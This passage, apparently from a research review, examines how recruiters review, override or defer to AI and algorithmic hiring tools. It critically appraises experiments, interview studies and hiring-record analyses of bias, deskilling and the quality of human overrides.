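This result can be reconciled with Wilson's, because reviewers can correct a substantial part of the bias in the scores without changing the decision. Suppose the algorithm gives a German applicant 80 and an equally qualified Turkish applicant 70. A reviewer who closes four points of the gap might change the scores to 78 and 72. If there is only one interview place, the German applicant still gets it.

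Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, compared several algorithms on a task with right answers. In 2019, online workers read eight real biographies and had to pick the four people in a particular occupation, such as the surgeons from a mix of surgeons and physicians. Men and women were equally represented. The workers received either no AI help, random recommendations, or recommendations from one of two trained models. One was a neural network, and the other was a simpler "bag of words" model, which uses the words in a text but not their order.

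The researchers measured bias as workers' accuracy for women minus their accuracy for men. If workers correctly picked 70% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones, the bias was −10 points. The table gives the results for three of the six occupations. Positive numbers favour women, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
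| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13* | +3 |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Word model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with word model | +15* | −16* | +7 |

With the neural network, people showed no significant bias in any of the six occupations. For paralegals, people using the network were less biased than either people alone or the network alone. With the word model, people's bias for paralegals was between their unaided bias and the model's, and their bias for surgeons matched the model's.

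Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias and that the word model seemed to induce it. The surgeon result is weaker evidence of induced bias than this conclusion suggests. People who received random advice, which had no significant bias of its own, also favoured male surgeons by 13 points, so some of the 16-point bias with the word model may have come from the participants. The paper also describes the neural network as free of significant bias, but its results show significant differences for paralegals, physicians and surgeons.

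People followed the word model more than the neural network, even when it was wrong. Depending on the occupation, they accepted 70% to 81% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. The researchers suggest that people found the word model's reasoning easier to understand. This is a guess, because participants saw only the recommendations, in the same format for both models. The word model's mistakes may have looked more plausible.

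People's willingness to follow the word model also made them more accurate. They identified 74% of the surgeons with the word model, 68% with the neural network and 61% without either model. An employer that tested only accuracy would choose the word model and might get more biased decisions.

None of these experiments clearly shows people amplifying a tool's bias. The main reason to expect amplification is selective adherence, the tendency to accept an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype and question it when it does not. A reviewer who did this would correct mistakes that favoured a minority and leave those that harmed it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite a 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found selective adherence.

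The study's own evidence for selective adherence was slight. Participants with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. Prejudice against Turkish managers did not predict how much participants changed the scores. Wilson's experiment also counts against selective adherence, because participants followed severe bias for high-status jobs equally whether it matched stereotypes or went against them. The subgroup who called the AI unimportant resisted the stereotypical bias and followed the other, which is the opposite of selective adherence.

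Participants in the third experiment were more like the recruiters employers rely on. Uta Wilkens and colleagues gave a simulated AI tool to 139 people with HR expertise, according to *Publication in IJHRM*, a summary from the lead researcher's university, Ruhr University Bochum. Each participant chose a candidate for each of two medical jobs, chief radiologist and technical assistant. The tool ranked three men and two women for each job, with a man first and an almost equally qualified woman second.

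ZME Science's *Can AI help us reduce hiring bias* reports on a study in which the odds of choosing a woman rose by 154% when the AI's explanations mentioned diversity and by 308% when the employer had diversity guidelines. The odds were 437% higher for the radiologist job than for the assistant job.

Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. For example, if 20% of participants would otherwise have chosen a woman, a 154% increase in the odds would raise that to 39%, and a 308% increase to about 50%.

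These results show that people with HR expertise will depart from an AI ranking when they have a reason to. They are weaker evidence about correcting bias, because placing one of two nearly equal candidates first is not necessarily biased. The guidelines may also have worked because participants learned from them which choice the employer preferred. Still, Wilkens and colleagues found that a reliable tool alone was not enough to make hiring more diverse, and that participants thought more consciously about the relevant information under these conditions.

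All four experiments used staged tasks. Kaya and Bogers note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together, and live hiring data raise further questions.

### Bias training as a remedy

Many employers already train staff to recognise unconscious bias, often with an implicit association test (IAT). In Wilson's version, participants pressed keys to sort faces or names by race, and words such as "competent" and "unskilled" by status, as fast as they could. A person who is quicker when white faces share a key with high-status words is assumed to associate the two. Some participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards.

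Those who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs. In its announcement, the University of Washington described this as a 13% drop in bias.

The statistical support is weaker than that description implies. The order of the tasks significantly changed the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006). But no follow-up comparison between pairs of conditions was significant, so the 13-point figures are trends, and the experiment can't show which jobs or groups the test affected.

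The experiment also does not show that the test protected people against biased AI. If the test had protected them, its effect should have depended on which recommendations they saw, but Wilson and colleagues found no significant evidence of this when they analysed jobs, recommendations and task order together (p = 0.62). The test may have changed participants' choices in general without making them any less likely to follow the software. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either.

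The test also differed from usual training because the researchers introduced it as a measure of speed and accuracy and explained its real purpose only at the end. An employer that discussed the results with its recruiters might achieve more, or might make them defensive.

Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, write that organisations have spent millions of dollars on diversity training with little evidence that it increases diversity. In their own field experiment, training based on behavioural research did lead to more diverse hiring, which they call a promising proof of concept. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that training helps recruiters notice when their software is biased.

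Training could instead focus on the software. Wilson and colleagues recommend teaching people about unfamiliar biases as well as common stereotypes, because participants who resisted the stereotypes missed the unfamiliar biases. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest using a scenario like theirs as a training exercise. No one has yet tested either proposal with working recruiters.

Even a well-trained recruiter would struggle to identify bias from a single vacancy. If an unbiased tool picked two of Wilson's four equal candidates at random, it would pick both white men one time in six. It would do so in three consecutive vacancies only once in 216 times, so the pattern soon becomes suspicious to anyone who keeps count. Recruiters who handle one vacancy at a time are unlikely to keep count unless the employer gives them the totals.

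## What recruiters say they control and what they leave to AI

Participants in the experiments could do little except follow or reject a recommendation. Recruiters at work can also search in another way, skip a step that their employer requires, or change the tool itself. Researchers have learned about these practices mainly by interviewing recruiters and, at one company, by watching them work.

Interviews reveal recruiters' reasons and routines, and an hour's conversation can bring out contradictions that a questionnaire would miss. They cannot show how common a practice is, because the samples are small and consist of volunteers. They also cannot show whether a practice changed who got the job, because nobody knows who would have been hired without it. Recruiters may also describe their own work inaccurately, and Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness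 in AI-Driven Hiring*, acknowledges that interviews cannot fully separate what recruiters do from what they say they do.

### How recruiters worked around earlier tools

For *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021), Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and other HR staff between June and September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Eight mainly discussed software that finds candidates, and seven discussed software that assesses them.

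One technical recruiter used LinkedIn Recruiter and ZipRecruiter every day but kept the work as manual as she could. She wrote her own Boolean searches and often re-sorted the results, which she described as a way to "skirt the AI functionality". She worried that the matching algorithm would overlook people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements, with whom she'd had a lot of success.

Her broad searches gave the software little information about what she wanted, so its top matches were often poor. When she looked for someone with experience of the programming language Python, the top result was a person who had used it but never specialised in it. Such results confirmed her low opinion of the software and her confidence in her own searching, although her loose search terms had helped to cause them. Her discretion also depended on the vendors, and she had noticed that the websites were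 removing manual search options.

Other recruiters tried to change the tool. A sourcer with 22 years' experience "liked" suggested candidates to teach the software his preferences. After he liked several people from Google, it stopped showing him anyone else, and he had no precise way to correct this. The technical recruiter avoided such votes because she shared her employer's account and did not know how her votes would affect the candidates her colleagues saw.

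A talent acquisition manager had more direct control. When he marked an assessment himself, his score replaced the software's, and the software learned from his marks and those of the hiring managers. But he also set a threshold score to preserve the time the ranking saved. An HR analyst who used a different product said reviewers rarely looked at the lowest-scoring candidates. If people mark only the candidates above a threshold, the software learns little about good applicants below it.

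The experienced sourcer also got around his employer's rule that candidates complete an automated assessment. The assessment put off the highly skilled people he was trying to attract, so he used an override to ask them the questions himself. He called one of the people he exempted the best hire he ever made. This shows why a recruiter might risk breaking the rule, but it isn't evidence that the assessment was useless, because he already thought that person was exceptional.

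Li and colleagues compared four employers and found that recruiters were less involved in assessing candidates where there were more similar vacancies to fill. The employers ranged from an agency filling several dozen posts to a multinational hiring thousands of people for identical call-centre jobs. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because reading more applications takes more time.

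### What recruiters know about the employer

Fernandez Cruz interviewed 42 recruiters in the United States between October 2020 and August 2021. All worked in high-volume recruitment, where a vacancy typically attracts at least 250 applications, and 36 used LinkedIn Recruiter. They usually began by letting the software filter for formal requirements, such as a degree or a number of years' experience. Most then departed from its matches based on what they knew about the employer.

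Such knowledge is one of the better arguments for letting recruiters override software, but in these interviews it often included knowledge of the employer's prejudices. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. Other recruiters estimated people's ages from their graduation years, or judged from a photograph whether someone had enough "polish". A manager asked one executive recruiter to find people who would "feel comfortable" in the Asia-Pacific region, which the recruiter took as an indirect request for only Asian candidates.

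Eighteen of the 42 recruiters said that managers had directly asked them to meet quotas for race or gender. To find suitable people, recruiters searched profiles for phrases such as "Black Business Student Association". Fernandez Cruz does not say whether any of these practices were legal, but describes a "paradox of fairness" in which employers buy software to standardise the search and recruiters then judge the results unsystematically.

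An override log would not reveal this problem. If the legal recruiter rejects the top match because of a political banner, the log will record that a human overrode the software, as it would if she had spotted a false qualification.

Recruiters' guesses can also become data. A recruiter for an education nonprofit rated applicants' leadership from 1 to 5, based partly on how selective their past roles were and how many people they had influenced. He gave an after-school tutor a 2 but counted editing a student newspaper as extraordinary leadership. He called the ratings a "best guess" but uploaded them to the applicants' files, where a colleague might mistake them for measurements.

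Six recruiters kept strictly to the listed requirements. Some knew too little about the employer to do anything else. One agency recruiter, for example, said he didn't know much about the firm he was recruiting for. Some worked under strict instructions from hiring managers. These six had less discretion than their colleagues, which made their searches more consistent, but they did not necessarily trust the software more.

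Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues, in *Considerations on Human-AI Collaboration in Knowledge Work*, describe a similar limit on outside recruiters in Finland. One said that recruiters in that position "deliver what is asked" and cannot fix the system. Another, who had moved from consulting to an in-house job, found it easier there to act on professional ethics.

The paper appears to use the same 15 interviews as the team's earlier work on trust. Participants did not need experience with AI to take part, so the paper is better evidence of what recruiters expected than of what they did. Most were open to AI as long as people stayed in control, and one wanted it to support recruitment "but not to make decisions". Four warned that automated screening could exclude unlikely but excellent candidates. One of these recruiters remembered a former butcher who became one of the best salespeople in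 the organisation.

The Finnish experts nevertheless considered finding and recommending candidates suitable for automation, along with administration and routine messages, because it did not necessarily require special knowledge of recruitment. They wanted to hand over this routine work and make the hiring decision themselves. But when a recruiter reads only the applications the AI recommends, the AI has in effect rejected the other applicants.

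### A company that kept people involved at every step

In *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman could compare what people said with what they did, because they had spent 726 hours over seven months observing recruitment at a large consumer-goods company they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places on its graduate programmes.

MultiCo had bought software that measured applicants' traits through short games. An algorithm compared these traits with those of high-performing employees and scored each applicant's similarity as a percentage. The HR team wanted the software to make selection fairer. A pilot seemed to confirm that the company needed it, because assessors tended to choose extraverts, while top performers were less extraverted than the average employee.

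HR managers repeated this finding at every final selection panel as an example of human bias, but it was weaker evidence than they suggested. The pilot included only 40 top performers, whom the company had identified by their appraisal scores, which can also be biased. The algorithm learned from the same 40 people.

The HR team insisted on human involvement at every stage. After the games, staff used the scores to select candidates by hand instead of letting the software reject them automatically. But at first they applied a fixed rejection threshold, which gives the same result whether a person or software applies it, so their review did not affect who was rejected until they began to make exceptions.

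The team kept more discretion over the video interviews. The software could score these too, but the team considered its scores unreliable and rated the answers itself, using a standard form. Junior managers assessed the candidates at the next stage, and senior managers made the final choice.

Once the software was in use, the HR team made exceptions to the threshold and managers overruled the AI's assessments. The data scientists blamed them for using the software incorrectly. Both sides could appeal to fairness, since a fixed threshold treats all applicants alike and exceptions let people correct mistakes. But an employer that wants staff to make exceptions can't be completely consistent.

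Recruiters can also influence software while developers are still building it. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), by the same three researchers, follows the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation over two years. The developers initially wanted to get recruitment experts "out the loop". Van den Broek and colleagues report that the developers instead alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and that the two groups learned from each other. Recruiters who helped develop the system could shape every later recommendation, but recruiters whose employer buys a finished product rarely have that opportunity.

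### Control over the final decision

Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 for a study of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text and other content). Nineteen were among the 560 people they contacted through LinkedIn, and the other three came through acquaintances and referrals. All 22 had recently used generative AI in hiring, so the study excludes recruiters who avoid it.

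Participants overwhelmingly said they alone controlled their hiring decisions. The table compares what five of them said about control with the work they left to AI.

| Recruiter | Claim about control | Work left to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Director, 27 years' experience | The team does not use AI for "real decisions" | Drafting interview questions and a scoring sheet from a recorded talk with the hiring manager |
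| Director, experience not given | The interview tool "doesn't make decisions" | Finding and organising what a candidate said, for example about pay |
| Specialist, 13 years' experience | "I'm the deciding factor, right?" | Summarising interviews, after which "I don't have to do anything" |
| Specialist, experience not given | The tool is "basically like a filter" | First screening of candidates, which she does not feel she has to double-check |
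| Senior specialist, 10 years' experience | "I still feel I'm in control" | Approving applicants for interview and summarising conversations |

The claims are partly true, because in each case a person could still choose one candidate over another. But these recruiters thought of control as making the final choice and did not count the earlier work that determined which candidates they saw and what they knew about them.

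The senior specialist in the last row moves applicants forward "almost blindly" once her agent has approved them, and she felt in control because she remained responsible. Being responsible gives her a reason to check the agent's work, but it doesn't help her recognize when the agent has made a mistake. According to Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, she would need to be able to recognize mistakes as well as have the power to intervene.

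### How AI shapes decisions through criteria and summaries

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it creates the framework for people's decisions and the information they use. The director with 27 years' experience, for example, used Google's Gemini to transcribe his conversation with a hiring manager and pick out its themes. His team then used AI to write the interview questions and the rubric, a list of qualities on which interviewers score each candidate. He said they didn't have to do much to it after that.

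His team once used a rubric without checking it properly. The seventh item did not belong, and nobody noticed until staff wondered whether they should have asked the candidates about it. According to Surati and colleagues, the mistake led to inappropriate rankings.

A single irrelevant item can change who is chosen. Suppose interviewers score two candidates from 1 to 5 on each of seven items. On the six items relevant to the job, Anna gets six 4s, for a total of 24, and Ben gets five 4s and a 3, for 23. On the seventh, which is irrelevant, Anna gets a 2 and Ben a 5, so Ben wins by 28 points to 26. People gave every score and made the final choice. The software recommended neither candidate, so there was no recommendation to override, and the usual measure of human control would not detect a problem.

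Summaries affect the evidence in a similar way. One recruiter asks an AI note-taker to summarise a candidate's answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. He said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review the full transcript. The senior specialist tells her tool what to look for, such as experience with large corporate clients, but the software selects which of the candidate's remarks to include. She then copies the result into the candidate's scorecard. If the summary leaves out a good example, a manager who was not at the interview has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

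The interviews make this influence plausible but cannot show how large it is. Surati and colleagues did not compare AI-written rubrics with those the same recruiters would have written, or measure how much recruiters changed the drafts. Employers copied old job descriptions and relied on hurried notes long before generative AI. A recruiter who carefully edits an AI draft may end up with better criteria and still control them. The interviews give more reason to worry about drafts that nobody checks than about drafts that recruiters edit.

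One recruiter did recognise AI's influence on decisions. This director used AI to build an ideal candidate profile, a job description and an interview plan, and said that it also helps to make decisions because "you are going to lean on it" for information.

### Why recruiters use AI they have doubts about

Many of the 22 recruiters did not feel they had freely chosen to use AI. One said the company was asking them to use it. Another company had made greater productivity through AI a goal for the coming year, and a senior manager there had told each employee to look for ways to use it more. A director believed every company would become an AI company and that those that did not use AI would die.

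Some of the pressure to use AI came from colleagues. A recruiter who saw others fill vacancies faster thought AI could save her a lot of time if she found an ethical way to use it. In one firm, staff pressed their chief executive for access to a company ChatGPT account, saying they needed it, and she questioned whether they did.

Applicants added to the pressure. Recruiters believed AI had made applying so easy that people no longer considered whether they were suitable. One asked why a salesperson would apply for a job as a content editor. More applications gave recruiters a reason to use AI filters, which gave applicants a reason to use AI to tailor their applications to those filters.

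The benefits were uneven. One director said that AI saved 60% of the working day. A junior recruiter found that writing a detailed prompt could take her longer than reading the document herself. Another sometimes felt that ChatGPT wasn't working when it wrote searches for her, but often just tried again later. A third said that she used it all the time, even though "sometimes it's helpful, sometimes it's not." The last two relied on AI without trusting it much. The complaints about quality concern the models of late 2025, so some may already be out of date.

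Surati and colleagues conclude that AI brought only marginal gains overall and may have led to worse hires. The first conclusion fits several participants' accounts, though not all. One specialist, for example, said that no recruiter's placement numbers had "gone through the roof". The second conclusion has less support. The same specialist blamed AI for high turnover among new staff, and she may be right, but employers would need to compare records of hires from before and after they adopted the software to find out.

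Recruiters can also welcome AI for one purpose and reject it for another. The specialist who left interview summaries to AI said she did not trust it "at all" for screening. In *Exploring the Duality of Perceptions*, Tandon, Dhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar mix of appreciation and aversion in written answers from 58 HR professionals in the UK and the United States, though they thought "wariness" or "caution" was often a better word than aversion. Respondents coped with their fears by embracing the algorithms, avoiding them or collaborating with them.

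These answers were about HR work in general, including pay and performance management. The mixture may therefore reflect different tasks, so it cannot show whether distrust is separate from low trust.

### Skills that recruiters lose, gain or never learn

Recruiters may need the skills they hand over to AI in order to check its work. Surati and colleagues found signs that some recruiters were losing these skills, and considered the problem particularly severe among junior staff. One first-year recruiter said she did not want to become unable to do her job without ChatGPT, and was trying to rely on it less. When the researchers asked which tasks she would not give to AI, she was sure there must be some but could not think of any.

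More senior people had lost patience with some tasks. The chief executive whose staff wanted a ChatGPT account no longer wanted to read résumés by hand, because it was like "reading a book". Surati and colleagues also count deciding what to delegate as a skill. On this view, recruiters become less skilled if they hand over one task after another without considering whether they should.

New recruiters who have used ChatGPT since their first week on the job may never have learned to assess a résumé without it, so "loss of skill" may be the wrong description for them. They would need to be taught, whereas experienced recruiters might need only occasional practice.

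The evidence about junior staff is thin. Only two of the 22 participants reported two years' experience or less, and six did not have their experience listed. The researchers asked whether people had lost any skills through relying on AI, and worded the question to make this easier to admit. That wording may have produced more honest answers, but it may also have led people to see ordinary convenience as a loss of skill. The researchers did not test how well the recruiters could work without AI.

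People also learned from AI. One senior specialist asked ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and she can now write a lookup formula herself. A recruiter who fills technical jobs asks AI to explain unfamiliar job descriptions in plain language. She said candidates hang up on recruiters who mispronounce the names of technologies.

The same recruiter knew the limits of this kind of learning. She also used AI to write screening questions, and thought she would know much more if someone trained her properly in the technology. Without that knowledge, she felt she was "just reading from a prompter", and she might not recognise a bad answer even to a good question.

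The recruiters whom Li and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had similar experiences with earlier tools. A beginner was surprised how easy it was to find candidates when the software suggested related search terms. More experienced recruiters used those suggestions to learn the vocabulary of professions they didn't know, even when they cared little for the software's matches.

### When AI corrected a recruiter's judgement

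The chief executive in the 2025 interviews said AI once changed her mind about an applicant. She had not wanted to hire her because someone on the team already knew the woman. After ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and she did very well on a take-home assessment, the chief executive hired her. She concluded that it was very important that ChatGPT was "not biased".

The case shows that a recommendation can make a person reconsider an objection unrelated to ability. It does not show that ChatGPT is unbiased, which would require comparing its recommendations for many applicants. The take-home assessment was also better evidence of the applicant's ability than the shortlist. The initial objection may have been partly justified, since employers have reason to be careful about favouritism when an applicant knows a member of the team.

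The talent acquisition manager interviewed by Li and colleagues gave a similar example. An applicant with 20 years' experience had received no calls back from other employers and thought age was part of the reason. The applicant made the shortlist at the manager's company, which based it on an AI-scored test of the job's main tasks. An analyst at another employer said that candidates came from a wider range of universities after the company introduced game-based assessments. Recruiters there had previously given weight to famous universities and earlier internships.

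In both cases, the employer changed what it measured as well as who or what did the measuring, so a work test marked by people might also have helped the older applicant. The director with 27 years' experience hoped to use AI more directly, to get "past the biases of my recruiters", but that hope is not evidence that the software does this.

### Distrust of polished applications

Much of the distrust that recruiters expressed in the 2025 interviews was about applicants' use of AI. They had once looked for résumés that closely matched the job description, but now a close match made them suspicious. One said there is "no such thing as a perfect candidate" and that she looks more carefully at the experience of anyone who seems perfect. Another treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag" that the résumé might come from a bot. Others found applications too polished, or fluent but empty.

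These signs are unreliable. Surati and colleagues call them ad-hoc methods, and nobody checked how often the recruiters guessed correctly. Applicants used bold type before ChatGPT existed. Applicants may also use AI to describe real experience more clearly, perhaps in a second language, so correctly identifying AI-written text does not show that its contents are false.

One recruiter said that colleagues at agencies had used AI to edit candidates' résumés before sending them to employers, and that this backfired when the candidates came across differently in interviews. A hiring manager who receives such a résumé may blame the applicant for the recruiter's edits.

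Applicants also face conflicting demands. Screening software often gives a higher score to a résumé that closely matches the job description, but a close match makes some recruiters doubt the résumé.

Recruiters had less faith in written applications, so they gave more weight to their impressions of people. They spoke of "gut instinct", and the senior specialist spoke of "vibe checks". Some also saw judging whether a person would fit in as the part of the job that AI could not take over. One wondered when she would stop being relevant, and had responded by learning to ask candidates more about "the human experience".

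Some of what recruiters call instinct is knowledge. A recruiter who has worked with a team for years may know that its manager gives little guidance, so new staff must work independently. She can state that as a requirement and ask every candidate about it. A feeling that someone would not fit in is much harder to check, and it may reflect a preference for people who resemble the existing staff. One participant admitted that her bias was "so imbued in all of our hiring".

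Surati and colleagues argue that AI may increase bias by pushing recruiters back towards such judgements. The recruiters' explanations support this argument, but the interviews cannot show that recruiters rely on instinct more than they used to. Fernandez Cruz's participants were already judging cultural fit in 2020 and 2021, before applicants had ChatGPT. But if the argument is right, these recruiters have given up influence over the criteria and the evidence, which others could inspect, and kept the instinctive judgement, which is the hardest part of the decision to examine.

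### Keeping recruiters' judgement in use

Li and colleagues recommend that vendors keep manual search options and let recruiters view those results alongside the AI's. The recruiter who searched by hand could then see whether her method produced better candidates. They also suggest that employers have someone review a random sample of applicants who score below the threshold.

Surati and colleagues propose adding deliberate effort to training by having recruiters explain their reasoning, including any gut feeling about a candidate, before they see the AI's output. Employers could also reward useful checks instead of speed alone. One participant wanted clearer "rules and boundaries" for AI, which would at least help first-year recruiters know what not to delegate. The researchers have not tested these measures.

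MultiCo's HR team was already challenging instinctive judgements before it introduced its algorithm. It removed résumés from selection events and asked managers who rejected someone for poor cultural fit to explain what they meant. Managers joked about "the bias-police" but generally accepted the practice. One told his colleagues that he had dismissed a candidate as soon as the man walked in, and invited them to challenge him. Employers could question AI-written criteria in the same way by asking what each item has to do with the job before anyone scores a candidate, which might have caught the seventh item in the director's rubric.

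## What hiring records and product tests show about human review

Recruiters can explain how they use software, but they seldom find out whether their overrides led to better hires. Employers' records can link those decisions to outcomes such as how long new employees stayed. Tests of hiring products provide evidence about the scores that recruiters are supposed to check.

### Recruiters who overruled a job test

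The most direct evidence about the quality of overrides comes from an online test for job applicants, a simpler tool than today's AI. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced the test. The study calls the people who used the results "managers", but the test's supplier called them recruiters, and they generally did not supervise the people they hired.

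The firms were filling simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm then rated them green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The typical employee left after 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. Employees hired after a location introduced the test stayed just over 25% longer, which suggests the ratings contained useful information.

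For each hire, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired. They divided the recruiter's total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. For example, suppose ten green, five yellow and five red applicants compete for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow hire creates seven exceptions because seven greens went unhired. The maximum is 60, since hiring four reds would create 15 exceptions per hire. The exception rate is therefore 7/60, or about 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

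Recruiters who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening stays by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average exception rate.

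### Why the pattern suggests error or bias

A recruiter may prefer a yellow applicant to a green one because of something the test missed, or because of a prejudice or mistaken belief. Hoffman and colleagues separate these reasons with a model in which hiring a person has this value to the recruiter:

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is the person's value to the firm, and *b* is anything else that attracts the recruiter, such as a shared interest or a trait the recruiter wrongly considers important. The weight *k* is 0 for a recruiter who considers only *a*, and 1 for one who considers only *b*. Recruiters cannot observe *a* directly, but interviews and résumés give them private information about it, which may be accurate or vague.

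In the model, recruiters make more exceptions when their private information is more accurate or when *k* is larger. More accurate information improves their hires, but a larger *k* makes their hires worse. In the hiring records, recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Those hires would have stayed longer if private information were the only reason for exceptions, so the result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error. The override formula predicts the same pattern when fewer than half of overrides are correct.

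The model cannot separate prejudice from honest mistakes, because *b* covers both. The result means that bad reasons for exceptions outweighed good ones among recruiters who made many, but recruiters may still have known something useful.

The data include hires but not job offers, which is their main weakness. If every green applicant turns a job down and the recruiter then hires a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the recruiter did not choose to make one. This might happen most often at unattractive workplaces, where people also leave sooner. To reduce the problem, Hoffman and colleagues compared recruiters within locations, averaged each recruiter's exception rate over many groups of applicants, and controlled for local unemployment. The result also held when they kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where recruiters were less likely to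 have run out of green applicants willing to take the job.

Some recruiters might instead have faced unusually weak green applicants. If so, the yellows they hired should have done better than the greens they passed over. The researchers could test this because some of those greens were hired at the same workplace in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, though this estimate was imprecise. When recruiters had hired a red first, the passed-over greens who were hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This comparison covers only applicants who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who never were.

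Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The records included output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and there was no evidence in that data that recruiters who made more exceptions had hired more productive people.

These results don't show that the firms should have banned exceptions. All the recruiters had discretion, so the study compares those who used it often with those who used it less, not with a firm that always followed the test. The employees also worked alone on simple tasks. Hoffman and colleagues think recruiters' private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs, and that recruiters who work alongside their hires have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs.

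### A Swedish retailer where diversity fell

Human selection can also change which groups get interviews. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional recruitment with a new algorithmic process at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using employment records and job applications. The algorithmic process reduced diversity, contrary to the company's intentions. The researchers attribute this mainly to the interaction between people and the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm.

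Bursell describes the process in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements, took a personality test, and sometimes took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well they met the requirements and produced a list of qualified candidates for the recruiting managers.

People with non-European-sounding names made up a proportionate share of the list, and their test results were no worse than other applicants'. But managers dropped a disproportionate number of them when choosing whom to interview. Managers invited women in proportion to women's share of the list.

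Bursell and Roumbanis developed the concept of "meta-algorithmic judgment" to explain how recruiting managers may respond when their employer automates part of hiring. The managers were choosing among candidates an algorithm had already assessed, so they had to judge what its assessment meant and what else to consider. For instance, a manager might assume that everyone on the list can do the job and then choose whoever seems most likely to fit in.

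In an invented example, 30 of 100 applicants have non-European-sounding names, and the algorithm's list of 40 includes 12 of them, which is also 30%. Managers then invite ten people from the list, only one of whom has such a name. An auditor who tested only the algorithm would find nothing wrong. Counting overrides might not reveal the problem either, because managers inviting ten people must leave out 30 of the 40 anyway.

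The records do not show why managers made these choices. Diversity was greater when managers controlled the whole process, so a constant dislike of certain names cannot fully explain them. Bursell suggests that recruiters in a traditional process may create diversity in their own way, even if it is not the most meritocratic. For example, a store manager might hire someone a trusted employee recommended, which an automated list could prevent.

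This was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between the two processes, or between the people who applied, could have contributed to the fall. Those differences would not easily explain why managers dropped people who had done just as well on the tests. The Swedish managers made a proportionate list less proportionate, whereas most laboratory studies of bias tested how far people followed a biased tool.

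### Gender balance on a Danish job portal

Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex made the software's selection more balanced. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that the recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The software suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters consulted the suggestions for 37,070 vacancies and could also add people from their own searches. They used only manual search for the other 21,695.

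The researchers measured bias by conditional demographic parity, which compares a woman's chance of selection with a man's within a given pool of candidates:

ratio = P(selected | woman in the pool) / P(selected | man in the pool)

A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters contact eight in every 1,000 women and ten in every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. To represent the software acting alone, Kaya and Bogers took the same number of candidates for each vacancy as the recruiter had contacted, choosing those the software ranked highest.

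| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top picks | 0.699 |
| Contacted after manual search alone | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters consulted the software | 0.854 |
| Of these, chosen from the software's list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found in later manual searches | 0.876 |

The best-supported result is that recruiters came closer to parity than the software did on the same vacancies. On vacancies where recruiters consulted the software's list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top picks and 0.854 among the people the recruiters contacted. The ratio also rose from 0.734 among the candidates they viewed to 0.783 among those whose details they opened. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. This is plausible, but the records cannot establish the cause.

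The paper also concludes that combining people and software is fairer than manual search alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The table implies a difference of 0.041 between the two, while the text gives 0.063, which is the difference between the later searches and manual search alone. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.041 difference is statistically significant.

Recruiters chose when to consult the software, so the vacancies they searched manually may also have differed from the others. The pool for these ratios was every available CV, whatever the person's occupation. A vacancy for an electrician will usually produce a low ratio even if the recruiter is fair, because 81% of the CVs in that category belong to men. If recruiters skipped the software more often for such jobs, manual search would look less fair than it was.

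The software's own picks suggest that something like this happened. Their ratio was 0.710 where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. Human review did not contribute to that difference of 0.03, which is nearly as large as the combined method's advantage of 0.041.

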